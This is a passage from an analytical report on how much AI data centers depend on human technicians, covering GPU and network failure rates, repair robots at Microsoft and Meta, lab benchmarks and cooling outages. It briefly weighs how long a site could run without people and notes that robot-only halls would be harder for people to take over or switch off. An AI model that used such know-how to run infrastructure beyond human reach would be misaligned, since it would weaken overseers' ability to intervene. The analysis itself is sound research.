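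Real losses could also be higher than the formula predicts, partly because servers share equipment. At Meta, one switch connects all the GPUs in a rack, so a switch that fails permanently can cut off several healthy servers. A data center also needs storage machines and the computers that schedule work, and losing enough of those could stop a job even if most GPUs still worked.

Wear may also raise the failure rate over time. Zheng and colleagues found that only 25 percent of cases of silent data corruption in GPUs showed up in testing before deployment, and 40 percent appeared about a year after it. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more of them over time. These cases are a small share of all faults, but if other parts age in the same way, a constant failure rate is too optimistic. If the rate of 17 a day doubled after six months, 47 percent of the servers would be left after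 a year instead of 61 percent.

Servers can also fail together, because thousands of them contain the same parts and run the same software. A bad batch of memory chips or a faulty update could disable many at once. An AI system might fix the update by itself, but it couldn't replace the chips.

### Data centers that nobody can enter

Microsoft has tried running servers without any repairs. In 2018, for Project Natick, it sealed more than 850 ordinary servers in a steel vessel, filled the vessel with dry nitrogen and sank it off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. Microsoft raised the vessel two years later and reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. It suggested that they failed less often because nitrogen is less corrosive than the oxygen and moisture in normal air, and because there were no people inside to bump into things.

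That ratio is a rough estimate, based on only a handful of failures in each group. If the same improvement applied to the example site, 94 percent of its servers would survive a year at the lower failure rate and 84 percent at the higher one. But fewer than one in 100 of Natick's servers failed in two years, whereas the example site, without that improvement, would lose 39 in 100 in a single year even at the lower rate. AI servers contain different parts and run under much heavier loads, and nobody knows how much a sealed nitrogen atmosphere would help them. Microsoft also could not upgrade or repair a Natick server without bringing in a ship and lifting the whole vessel. It has since ended the project.

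A less drastic approach is to keep using servers after some of their parts have failed. *Hyrax*, a Microsoft study from 2023, describes software that switches off a broken memory module or drive so that the rest of the server can still be rented to cloud customers. In simulations, this cut the number of repairs by 50 to 60 percent. The server then has less memory or storage, so it has to take on smaller jobs.

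An AI data center would gain less from this. Drives and ordinary server memory caused only 32 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's training job, while GPUs and their built-in memory caused many more. To get a similar benefit, software would have to work around broken GPUs, as Huawei's does when it serves a model. That is harder in training because the software usually divides the work equally among identical servers.

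Data centers in orbit would have to do without repairs from the start. Newcomer's *The New Space Race* reports that a SpaceX rocket carried a Google test satellite with four TPUs into space in 2026. Researchers are using it to see how the chips hold up in orbit. Four chips are too few to give a useful failure rate for a cluster, but they could reveal problems that tests on the ground have missed.

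SpaceX and NVIDIA want to go much further by running AI computers in orbit. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA presented Kyber Galaxy, a computer with 72 GPUs for SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites. It weighs about half a metric ton, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). The design has no cables, which removes one kind of part that technicians on Earth have to reseat or replace. It can also recover from errors that charged particles cause in its chips, but it can't repair a GPU that fails permanently.

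The companies plan a first launch in 2027. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* lists repairs among the obstacles, along with heat, radiation and limited bandwidth. Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data* reports SpaceX's claim that orbital data centers will have "little operating and maintenance costs". No system of this size has flown yet, so there is no failure record to test that claim against.

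In late November, US regulators gave SpaceX permission to launch up to a million of these satellites. If each carried one Kyber Galaxy, about 1,400 would match the 100,000 GPUs at the example site. Losing one satellite would remove less than 0.1 percent of those GPUs, and the owner could launch a replacement instead of repairing it. The system wouldn't need technicians on site, but it would create more work for the people who build satellites and rockets.

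Orbital data centers also can't do everything a site on the ground can. NVIDIA expects them to run finished models and process satellite images, work that is easier to divide among separate machines than a large training run. And the owner can't get the hardware back. Engadget cites a *Financial Times* report that SpaceX had borrowed $43 billion in a deal that used NVIDIA chips as collateral, and the lenders would find it hard to recover chips from orbit.

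## Replacing failed parts, by people and by robots

A repair usually begins when monitoring software opens a ticket that identifies the failed part and its location. A technician then goes to the rack to make the repair. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe this process at Microsoft, where they are building robots to take it over. Nearly all of the work there is manual, and repairs usually take days, though technicians get to some urgent ones within hours.

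### Five attempts at one network link

Long connections between racks use optical fiber. At each end is a transceiver, a metal plug about as long as a finger, which turns electrical signals into light and back. A faulty link may go dead, or it may "flap", which means that it works normally for a while, loses a lot of data and then recovers. Microsoft's technicians usually try these repairs in order:

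1. Reseat the transceiver, by pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in.
2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber, if the two come apart.
3. Replace the transceiver.
4. Replace the cable.
5. Replace the equipment that the cable plugs into, such as the server's network card or the switch.

The technician tries only one step on the list per visit. If the link fails again, the software opens another ticket and someone comes back to try the next step. If each ticket waited a hypothetical two days, a link that needs a new cable would be unreliable for eight days, and the first three visits would fix nothing.

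Hong and colleagues call reseating "surprisingly effective", though they don't say how often it works. Reseating can improve the electrical contact, because even gold-plated connectors corrode a little. It also forces the transceiver to restart. Some of these visits therefore amount to restarting the transceiver by hand, and better remote controls might make them unnecessary.

Cleaning takes more skill. A speck of dirt on the end of a fiber can interrupt the light intermittently, possibly depending on temperature, humidity and vibration. Faster links also have more fibers to clean, because each fiber carries only about 100 gigabits per second. An 800-gigabit link needs eight fibers in a single cable, and the technician has to inspect the light-carrying core of each one and keep cleaning until all eight meet industry standards. Technicians skip this step for the many cables that leave the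 factory with their transceivers permanently attached.

To replace a cable between racks, a technician runs a new one through the channels beside and above the racks. If the new cable has separate transceivers, the technician then has to clean every connection before plugging it in.

Repairs can also cause new faults. To reach one transceiver, a technician often has to push other cables aside, and the movement alone can make those links lose data. If each repair has a probability q of causing another fault that needs a repair, then one original fault leads on average to

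1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q) repairs

At the example site's lower estimate of 17 faults a day, the site would need 19 repairs a day if q were 0.1 and 24 if q were 0.3. Hong and colleagues give no value for q, but they say this risk is one reason technicians at Microsoft rarely touch hardware until it fails.

### Getting at a failed GPU

A technician can unplug a transceiver while the switch keeps running, but has to shut down the whole server to reach a GPU, which also stops the GPUs that still work.

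In a typical liquid-cooled server with eight GPUs, each GPU is a module on a shared board, under a metal plate that carries coolant. To replace a failed GPU, a technician unplugs the network cables, disconnects the coolant and slides the server out of the rack. They lift off the cold plate, unscrew the dead module, fit a new one and spread fresh heat-conducting material on top. They have to tighten the screws in the right order and with the right force, because uneven pressure can damage the chip or leave a gap that makes it overheat. After reassembling the server, they check for leaks and run a stress test before returning it to the cluster.

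In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, the 72 GPUs sit in 18 flat trays, four to a tray. When a tray slides into the rack, its connections for power, coolant and traffic between GPUs plug together at the back, and the coolant couplings seal themselves when it comes out. Swapping a tray is therefore fairly quick, although the network cables on the front have to be unplugged and reconnected separately. But the GPUs are fixed to boards that also hold the main processor, so a technician can't replace a single GPU. Technicians instead swap the board or the whole tray and send the old one away for repair.

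The GB200 design would be easier for a robot to service in one respect, because sliding a tray along rails is a simpler and more predictable movement than unscrewing a module under a cold plate. The robot would still have to handle the network cables, lift a heavy tray without bending anything, and detect small leaks.

### Five levels of automation

Hong and colleagues rate repair robots on a five-level scale, which they adapted from the one that engineers use for self-driving cars.

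| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Technicians, by hand | Most repairs today |
| 1: operator assistance | A technician operates a machine | Microsoft's fiber-cleaning robot, used on its own |
| 2: partial automation | A machine does a specialized task under supervision or by remote control | Meta's trials of cable-swapping robots |
| 3: high automation | A machine does a whole task with limited supervision | What Microsoft wants from its cleaning robot and robot arm together |
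| 4: full automation | Machines do every repair without supervision | None |

Press accounts of Meta's trials fit Level 2, though Hong and colleagues didn't rate Meta's robots. Microsoft's team was working between Levels 2 and 3 in 2024, and found even the basic robots for Levels 1 and 2 challenging. It expected the later levels to be easier after reaching Level 2, but thought a fully self-maintaining data center was still many years away.

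The last step may not be easy, because a machine can reach Level 3 by doing one common task well, while Level 4 covers every repair, including those that come up once a year at a site and that nobody has practiced. A site at Level 3 could manage with a much smaller crew, but would still need them for whatever the machines couldn't do.

### Microsoft's robots for cables and dirt

Microsoft started with the network because failures there are common and spare links are expensive. Its first robot is an arm with a slim gripper that slides between the cables, gently moves them apart and takes hold of a transceiver by its pull tab. The gripper puts no pressure on the fiber. Cameras guide the arm to the right port.

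A second machine does the cleaning. The arm or a technician plugs in a transceiver with its cable attached, and the machine separates the two, photographs each fiber core and the inside of the transceiver, and cleans whatever fails the inspection. It then reconnects them before they can get dirty again. It inspects eight cores in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The whole job takes a few minutes, including unplugging the transceiver and plugging it back in.

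When the robot can't confirm that a connection is clean, it signals for human help. Hong and colleagues don't report how often that happens, though the frequency matters more than the 30 seconds. If the robot needed help with one connection in a hundred, a technician would only have to visit the racks occasionally, but at one in three, the site would need nearly as many visits as before.

The biggest problems were crowded cables and the variety of parts. Large data centers use tens of different transceiver designs. Some multi-fiber cables have flat ends and others have ends cut at an eight-degree angle, so the team had to build a mechanism that could tilt to inspect both.

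Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a web page about the company's robotics team, describes later work on crowded cables. One arm pushes a chopstick-like tool between the cables to clear a space around a port, and a second arm inserts the transceiver. The method doesn't require measuring force or planning a path for each cable. The team tested it on random cable arrangements, in simulation and with real arms. In a separate demonstration, a robot unplugged and replaced every connector on a GB200 switch. It guided each connector into its port by measuring how hard the connector pushed back.

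The switch demonstration is closer to real repair work than most laboratory tests, because it uses current AI hardware and covers a whole device. But on the page, Microsoft describes the success rate only as "high" and doesn't mention how long the job took or any use of these robots for everyday repairs.

Several companies already sell robotic patch panels, which are cabinets that move fibers between ports on command, and Nokia Bell Labs has demonstrated a mobile robot that switches fibers and checks the new path. These machines could help software route around a failed cable if a spare is in place, but they don't clean or replace the failed cable.

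If repair robots become reliable, they could also change when repairs happen. Hong and colleagues suggest that after reseating fixes several links on a switch, a robot could reseat all the others at a quiet time, before they fail. It could also notify the network software of the cables it was about to touch, so that the software could move their traffic elsewhere. Moving the traffic would reduce the harm from disturbed cables, though reseating healthy transceivers also creates more chances to disturb cables.

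### Meta's trials

Meta has gone further in testing such machines at working sites. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes a WIRED report on the tests, based on interviews with current and former Meta workers. At Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics has been practicing cable work since June 2025. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on. At the Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, machines from the industrial robot maker ABB reseat components.

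The robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Supervision is the bigger obstacle, because a robot that someone has to watch saves little labor however fast it works. A site could make up for slowness by buying more robots. If a technician needs two hours for an average repair and a robot needs four, the example site's 17 repairs a day would take 68 robot-hours. Three robots working around the clock could do that, and eight could handle the higher estimate of 48 repairs. Recharging would require a few more, but their cost would be small at a site with billions of dollars' worth of GPUs.

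Meta already uses simpler robots at several sites to move heavy racks and track inventory, but even these need human help. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. tbreak, a technology news site, reports that people have to open doors for robots or guide them from one building to another.

Meta has also acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling for NVIDIA's GB300 systems, according to TechRepublic. That work is probably different from Microsoft's demonstration on a GB200 switch, in which a robot put connectors back into a switch that people had already wired. Cabling a new system also means choosing the right cable among many, running it between machines without sharp bends, and leaving room for the other cables.

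An anonymous Meta worker told WIRED that a cable-swapping robot, if successful, could eventually eliminate up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. This is one person's guess, and TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* broadens it. Its headline has "up to 80% of human workload", and the article mentions a worker's fear that robots could replace 80 percent of technicians.

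It could still be right for people who spend most of their time on cables, especially while a site is adding new equipment. But it has little bearing on repairs after a training run has stopped, because network switches and cables caused only 36 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's training job.

Helen Oleynikova, who runs the company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution". She has a commercial interest in the field, but nothing in the accounts of Meta's trials contradicts her, and none of them includes a success rate, the number of completed repairs or a cost comparison. Meta says it needs more skilled workers and has started programs to train thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing trades.

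### Success rates in the laboratory

Two laboratory studies give a better idea of how well robots do individual steps. Researchers at the chip company Analog Devices tested a robot arm on a model of a fiber panel (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*). The arm had to pull out a single-fiber connector, brush its end on a cleaning pad and put it back in the same port. For each phase, they trained the robot with about 100 demonstrations in which a person guided it by moving a second arm.

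With one camera on its wrist, the arm grasped and reinserted the connector 36 percent of the time. With a second camera that showed the whole scene, and a different way of processing the images, the rate rose to 76 percent, the best of the six setups. Each setup had 48 trials. No whole number of successes out of 48 comes to 76 percent, so the figure is probably the product of separate success rates for grasping and inserting. With so few trials, the best setup's true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to nearly 90 percent.

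These tests used the easiest version of the task. Every other port on the panel was empty, because the robot's two-finger gripper was too clumsy to work between tightly packed connectors. On a real switch, neighboring cables would be in the way, and one plug would often hold eight fibers. A 76 percent success rate under these easier conditions is far too low for a robot to work unsupervised. But the researchers have published the design of the panel, which costs a few hundred dollars at most, so others can try to beat their score. Microsoft's and Meta's robots can't be compared this way.

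He and colleagues also explain why they gave up on conventional robot programming. In earlier work with car-style cable connectors, they wrote separate programs to find each connector, plan the movement and search for the socket by touch. The system was sensitive to lighting, and even a similar connector with a different number of contacts required significant reprogramming. Each connector also had to hang within five centimeters of its socket. This approach would require a great deal of engineering for every new kind of part, and data centers contain many kinds.

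AI may be able to do some of that engineering. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley gave AI coding agents control of eight robot stations, each with two arms, cameras and its own computer. People first helped the agents write programs that could tell success from failure and put the objects back for another try. The agents then worked alone. They read research papers, changed the training code, ran it on the robots, studied the failures and shared what worked with the agents at other stations.

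One task was to insert pins into holes four millimeters wide, and the agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. With eight robots, they got close to a perfect success rate in about 40 minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half with one robot. A robot that succeeds 50 times in a row probably has a true success rate above 94 percent, because at 94 percent it would manage such a streak less than 5 percent of the time. This estimate is slightly generous because the agents had many chances to produce a streak.

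The agents then wrote down what they had learned and used the notes to train the robots to insert a GPU into a motherboard. This result comes closest to replacing a failed GPU, but it is reported in the least detail. Xiao and colleagues report a "high success rate" but give neither a percentage nor a number of trials. Their headline figure of 99 percent covers only pushing a T-shaped block into position, organizing pins in a box and cutting a zip tie.

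Xiao and colleagues also count a task as successful if the robot manages it within a fixed number of retries, which they set at eight. If the tries were independent and each worked 44 percent of the time, at least one of eight would succeed in

1 − 0.56⁸ = 99 percent

of cases. The robots' tries weren't independent, since each followed from the failure before it, and recovering from a failure is a useful skill in a repair robot. But an expensive part may not survive seven bad attempts. The ENPIRE robots limit their grip force so that a misaligned part stalls instead of breaking, which reduces this risk.

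The GPU task also leaves out most of a real repair, and is closer to upgrading a desktop computer than to repairing a liquid-cooled rack. The motherboard lay open on a bench, and the robot began near the slot with the GPU already in position for the difficult part. The task did not include shutting down a server, draining or disconnecting coolant, removing a cold plate or tightening screws.

Still, ENPIRE weakens one argument for a lasting need for people. If every new part required months of work by robotics engineers, automation would spread slowly through a building with thousands of kinds of parts. The agents in the study learned a new insertion task from notes on an old one. However, while all three coding agents could push the T-shaped block into place in simulation, two failed with real robots, where friction and small differences between machines made the results harder to predict.

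### Better parts or better hands

The alternative to making robots more skillful is making hardware easier for them to handle. The electrical end of a transceiver follows a common standard, but the end that people hold varies in shape, color, material and stiffness. A robot may need a new gripper or more training for each variation, though a person hardly notices them. Hong and colleagues argue for fewer designs, and ones that are easier for machines to grip.

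A company that buys hundreds of thousands of identical parts is in a good position to demand designs that robots can service more easily. GB200 trays already have fewer connections to make by hand than older liquid-cooled servers, and NVIDIA's design for computers in orbit has no cables at all. Hardware already installed will keep its old design, but AI companies replace their hardware often enough that this won't limit robots for very long.

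Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* describes robots that would handle equipment from assembling racks to taking them apart. Halls built for such robots could be packed more densely than halls where people have to reach everything. Robots could also wire efficient network layouts that are too complicated for people to install by hand. Both changes would save money, but they would make it harder for people to take over if the robots failed or if someone wanted to switch them off.

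Robot designers also disagree about whether to build many specialized machines or one general-purpose robot, perhaps with a human shape. Microsoft's team favors small units that share common parts and can move along a rack or a row. Hong and colleagues reject humanoids for most data center tasks because the human body isn't very good at them. Racks can hold about 2.3 meters of equipment, and even skilled technicians struggle to remove heavy parts above their heads. Fingers are too thick for the gaps between cables, so technicians sometimes can't reach the tab on a transceiver and pull on the cable instead. Small units are also cheaper and easier to repair, and operators can introduce them a few at a time.

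People who favor humanoids point out that existing buildings, tools and carts suit the human body. A single humanoid could carry a part from the storeroom, open the door, swap the part and then help in the cooling plant. Meta's difficulties with doors and floor cables partly support this argument, although wheeled robots can also open doors, and data center owners can motorize them.

Microsoft's argument seems stronger for common tasks at the rack. A thin gripper fits into spaces too small for a hand, and a site that reseats transceivers every day can keep a specialized machine busy. But few owners would buy a specialized robot for a repair that comes up twice a year, so a site could use specialized machines for most repairs and still need people or a general-purpose robot for the rest.

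Robots of any shape need repairs too, and Hong and colleagues want to avoid a future in which data center technicians become robot technicians. Shared parts would help, and robots might eventually repair each other, but the team's robots can't do that yet.

### From one step to a whole repair

A robot that can't recover from mistakes completes a ten-step repair only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds with probability p, the whole repair succeeds with probability p¹⁰. The next table uses the example site's estimates of 17 and 48 hand repairs a day.

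| Success rate per step | Success rate for ten steps | Failed repairs a day, out of 17 | Failed repairs a day, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 6.8 | 19 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If robots succeeded at each step 99 percent of the time, a person would still have to finish one or two repairs a day at the lower estimate. If a technician came once a week, about 11 servers, or 0.1 percent of the site, would be waiting. So robots could make a crew much smaller, and its absence much less urgent, well before they could replace it. This assumes that a failed repair leaves only one server broken, but a robot that dropped a tray or tore out a bundle of cables would do more harm than the original fault.

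No published trial comes close to testing a whole GPU repair this way. The table below shows the furthest stage each task has publicly reached.

| Task | Furthest stage | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Moving racks, tracking inventory | Regular use | Meta |
| Pressing a power button on a small computer | Regular use | Meta |
| Moving a fiber to another port | Commercial product | Robotic patch panels |
| Switching a server off and on | Trial at a data center | Meta, with Kinova |
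| Swapping network cables | Trial at a data center | Meta, with Watney |
| Reseating components | Trial at a data center | Meta, with ABB |
| Inspecting and cleaning fiber | Prototype | Microsoft |
| Inserting a transceiver among other cables | Laboratory | Microsoft |
| Inserting a GPU into an open motherboard | Laboratory | Xiao and colleagues |
| Running a new cable between racks | None known | |
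| Replacing a network card or switch | None known | |
| Replacing a GPU or tray in a liquid-cooled rack | None known | |

The last row matters most for AI training. In Meta's training job, 205 of the 406 interruptions with a named physical part came from GPUs or their memory. A reset would fix many of those, but the rest need the repair that no robot has publicly done.

Robots for the other half would help only modestly. If the example site lost 17 servers a day at first and nobody repaired anything, 61 percent of its servers would be left after a year. If robots fixed every fault in switches and cables, 64 percent would be left. If they could also clear every PCIe fault by reseating a part, which is very optimistic, 74 percent would be left.

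## Keeping the machines cool

Servers fail one at a time as long as coolant keeps flowing. If it stops, every GPU in a hall overheats at once, however well technicians have maintained the servers.

### From the chip to the roof

The coolant, usually treated water or a mix of water and glycol, runs through narrow channels in each GPU's cold plate. In NVIDIA's GB300 racks, it leaves the cold plates at about 45 to 55°C, according to the blogger manishklach. It then flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet that holds the pumps, filters and heat exchanger. The CDU regulates the coolant's flow and temperature and passes its heat to the building's water loop, as ASME's *Critical cool down* explains. Chillers or cooling towers, often on the roof, cool this water.

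Cold plates capture only 50 to 80 percent of the heat, according to GSI's *Data Center Liquid Cooling*, a set of notes from a German research center. A liquid-cooled hall therefore usually has an air-cooling system to maintain as well.

Liquid cooling requires a large flow of coolant. Alliance Chemical, a company that sells coolant, says removing each kilowatt of heat takes about 1.5 liters a minute if the coolant warms by 10°C. If liquid carried away 80 percent of the example site's 150 MW of heat, the pumps would have to move 180,000 liters a minute, or three cubic meters a second.

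### Seconds without coolant, minutes without chillers

A high-power chip can reach its thermal limit in less than a second when the pumps lose power, according to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) says that dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in seconds. Both companies sell equipment that protects against this, so a rough calculation is a useful check on their claims.

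Suppose that a GPU gives off 1,000 watts under a cold plate containing half a kilogram of copper. Copper takes 385 joules per kilogram to warm by one degree. Without flow, and ignoring the little coolant left in the plate, the temperature rises by

1,000 / (0.5 × 385) = 5.2°C per second

A chip that starts 30 degrees below its limit reaches it in about six seconds, and one that starts five degrees below reaches it in about one. Vertiv's figure therefore seems right only for a chip that runs close to its limit, but Schneider Electric's estimate of "seconds" is realistic. The chip slows down as it gets too hot and then switches itself off, which usually saves it. Vertiv warns that memory, power regulators and storage may not have the same protection.

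A chiller failure is slower as long as the pumps keep running, because the heat first has to warm all the water in the building's loop. The time this takes is

t = V × c × ΔT / P

where V is the volume of water, c is the heat it absorbs per cubic meter and degree (about 4,200 kilojoules), ΔT is the temperature rise that the servers can tolerate, and P is the heat they give off. With 1,000 cubic meters of water (an invented volume), a margin of 10 degrees and 120 MW of heat, the example site would have about six minutes. To get an hour, it would need about 10,000 cubic meters, enough to fill four Olympic swimming pools.

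Older computer rooms give staff more time to respond when cooling fails. *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21* (Latif, 2021) describes a chilled-water failure at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that began at about 11 a.m. The room warmed gradually, and monitoring software didn't start shutting down servers until around 1 p.m. Bruno Berti of the data center company NTT told Data Center Dynamics that operators have much less time when liquid stops flowing (*How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*).

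Many of these failures start with electrical problems. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* points out that a power failure stops the cooling plant immediately, while batteries keep the servers running and producing heat. Operators can put the pumps on batteries too, but Vertiv says most liquid-cooled sites have no dedicated backup power for cooling.

### What the controls do and what people do

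Control software makes routine adjustments and switches to backup equipment when something fails. In most failures, redundant pumps, sensors or whole units take over and the servers keep working, according to Schneider Electric. The site then has one fewer spare until somebody repairs the original.

Technicians usually maintain and repair cooling systems by hand. They clean dirt out of heat exchangers, add chemicals that prevent corrosion, replace leaking fittings and free seized valves. Software can detect most of the problems from a change in pressure, flow or temperature, but it can't do the physical work.

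Much of the upkeep can wait for weeks or months. *MDW01* (2025), a maintenance notice from the cloud company Cirrascale, gives a window of October 8 to November 9 for a quarterly cooling-tower inspection at a Chicago data center, so the exact day evidently didn't matter much. Neglected coolant takes longer to do harm. Even Alliance Chemical, which has an interest in making customers worry about coolant, says only that a badly planned cooling system can start to corrode the channels in the cold plates within 18 months. It says a good one runs cleanly for five years.

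Liquid cooling is also new to many of the people who maintain it. In *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, Davis and Bizo (2023) warn that it introduces new ways to fail and makes it less clear who is responsible for what. Data Center Post reports that in some early systems the failure of a single valve, pump or controller can stop a whole loop, and that maintenance procedures vary widely between sites and suppliers. Better designs would fix these single points of failure without any robots.

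### Thirteen chillers to restart by hand

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a Microsoft data center campus in Sydney. The voltage dipped briefly and chillers across the campus shut down. Some restarted by themselves, but 13 needed someone to restart them by hand. The night team had three people for this, and the chillers were on the roofs of several buildings.

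The team went from building to building. By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in the loop was so hot that the chillers' protection system prevented them from starting. These five cooled two data halls, which also had two standby chillers. One standby chiller tripped again within minutes, leaving the halls with one working chiller when they needed at least four.

The table combines times from Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), The Register's *Microsoft admits slim staff and broken automation contributed to Azure outage* (2023) and Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, which all draw on Microsoft's own reviews.

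| Time after the voltage dip | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | The two halls' five main chillers fail to restart |
| 1 hour | Staff reach the roof to inspect the chillers |
| 1 h 49 min | Monitors report failures in storage and databases |
| 2 h 34 min | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 2 h 39 min | The chiller manufacturer's technicians arrive |
| 2 h 53 min | Staff start shutting down the remaining equipment remotely |
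| 3 h 31 min | The chillers are running again |
| 4 h 49 min | The halls are back at normal temperature |
| 6 h 29 min | All equipment has power again |
| 14 hours | Most services have recovered |

Switching off the servers reduced the heat entering the water, and 38 minutes later the loop had cooled enough for the chillers to start. Software could have reduced the load much earlier. With one of the four chillers they needed working, the halls might have kept about a quarter of their servers running.

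The heat had also damaged storage hardware. According to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out*, Microsoft's diagnostic tools were no help while the storage servers were down, so technicians removed and reinstalled components one by one to find the faulty ones. They had to put some faulty parts back temporarily to recover all the data. Microsoft's recovery software also slowed the work by marking some healthy machines as unhealthy.

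Microsoft first said the night team was too small for a campus of that size and temporarily raised it from three to seven. In its final review, however, it said that the figure of three counted only staff qualified to work on the cooling and power equipment, and that those three would have been enough if they had restarted the chillers for the busiest halls first. Microsoft has since changed the emergency procedure to use that order and updated the control system so that the chillers should restart automatically.

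The incident is good evidence that a modern data center can depend on a few people reaching a roof in time, but weaker evidence that this dependence will last, because Microsoft's main fix was software. Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data center operations in the region, said the automatic restart should have worked and nobody should have had to go onto the roof.

Staff took an hour to reach the roof. The example site's water would last about six minutes after a complete chiller failure, so a large AI hall might have shut down long before they got there. In a hall like that, automatic controls have to prevent the shutdown, and people are useful mainly for restarting the hall.

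Restoring cooling can take a long time. In May 2026, a cooling failure at a northern Virginia data center run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cut power to part of the site and damaged hardware. SingleStore's *AWS Outage May 2026* says that cooling took more than 20 hours to return to its previous level. Amazon had not explained what went wrong in early reports, such as The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia*, so it is unclear how much of that time went into manual repairs.

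Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) gives a clearer account of its own more recent failure. A fault in a UPS stopped all the chillers and water pumps. Staff shut down computers to reduce the heat, traced the fault to a blown inverter, and switched the affected equipment to a direct grid connection so they could restart the cooling. An AI system with access to the controls could have shut down the computers, and perhaps switched the power connection if the breakers were motorized, but replacing the inverter is a job for an electrician.

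### The crew that caused the outage

People can also break a working cooling system. In November 2025, a data center in Aurora, Illinois, overheated, halting trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours. The data center's owner, CyrusOne, said the building never lost power.

Cooling towers need preparation for winter because their water can freeze. The day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors at Aurora switched the towers to cold-weather mode. CyrusOne told Bloomberg that they had not followed the standard procedure for draining the towers, which overloaded the cooling system (*CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. A confidential report on the outage also describes both mistakes, according to Carrier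 Management (2025).

Staff error started the outage and then made it worse. But the building was also about 20 years old and lacked automation for some critical functions. Industry executives told Carrier Management that outdated cooling equipment and a lack of controls to override human mistakes were also to blame. CyrusOne had outsourced the running of about 50 North American data centers to the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle, and some potential customers had gone elsewhere partly because they wanted more CyrusOne employees on site.

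CyrusOne then revised its winter procedures, added engineers at the site and expanded training, and it also installed more backup cooling (Dey, 2025, *Data center operator CyrusOne adds more cooling after outage, Bloomberg News reports*). The backup equipment may help less than it seems, because Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* argues that spare chillers offer limited protection when the fault lies in something they share, such as pipes, controls or operating procedures.

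*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) lists human error as a contributing factor in nine out of ten data center outages, but doesn't treat it as a primary cause. The most frequent error is failing to follow an established procedure, according to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026).

An AI system running a data center without people would therefore avoid some failures but be unable to repair others. Outage statistics can't show which effect is larger, because they leave out failures that people prevent, such as when a technician notices a noisy bearing and replaces the pump in time. Automation also fails in its own ways, as Microsoft's recovery software did in Sydney.

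### The example site's cooling plant

Small cooling faults would probably be routine at the example site. Meta's training job had two cooling interruptions in about ten weeks on a third as many GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, the example site would have about 30 a year. Two events are a small sample, so the true number could be anywhere from 4 to 110. Most of these faults would probably affect one server or rack.

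Maintenance visits would be more frequent. If the site had 300 pumps, CDUs, chillers and towers (again an invented number) and each needed a visit once a quarter, technicians would make 1,200 visits a year, or just over three a day.

Serious failures are much rarer. Donnellan and colleagues report a 2025 survey in which about one operator in 20 had had a serious or severe outage in the previous three years. That is roughly one outage per 60 years of operation, counting all causes, and many operators run more than one site. The record may be worse at large AI sites, since companies built some of them quickly with little backup equipment. Donnellan and colleagues say nobody understands failures at such sites well yet.

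How soon the site would miss its cooling crew depends on its spares. Take a hall with seven chillers that needs four, like the pair of halls in Sydney, and suppose that each chiller fails independently once every two years on average. If nobody repairs any of them, the share of chillers still working after t years is s = exp(−t/2), and the chance that at least four of the seven remain is

P = Σ C(7,k) × sᵏ × (1 − s)⁷⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 7

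where C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k chillers out of seven.

| Time without repairs | Enough cooling, with three spare chillers | Enough cooling, with no spares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 99.5% | 61% |
| 6 months | 95% | 37% |
| 1 year | 72% | 14% |
| 2 years | 23% | 2% |

With three spares, a hall could probably go without chiller repairs for half a year. A hall that fell to three working chillers could still run at about three-quarters of its load. The table uses an invented failure rate, and if chillers failed twice as often, every time in it would be half as long.

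The assumption that cooling units fail independently is more doubtful. In Sydney, one voltage dip stopped all five of the chillers that were running. w.media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* reports that a power sag took every cooling unit offline at a Microsoft site in western Europe in November 2025. A site without a crew might run for months and then lose a hall in minutes, with nobody there to restart equipment that the software couldn't. A strike by cooling technicians would have much the same effect, and its organizers couldn't choose when the cooling failed.

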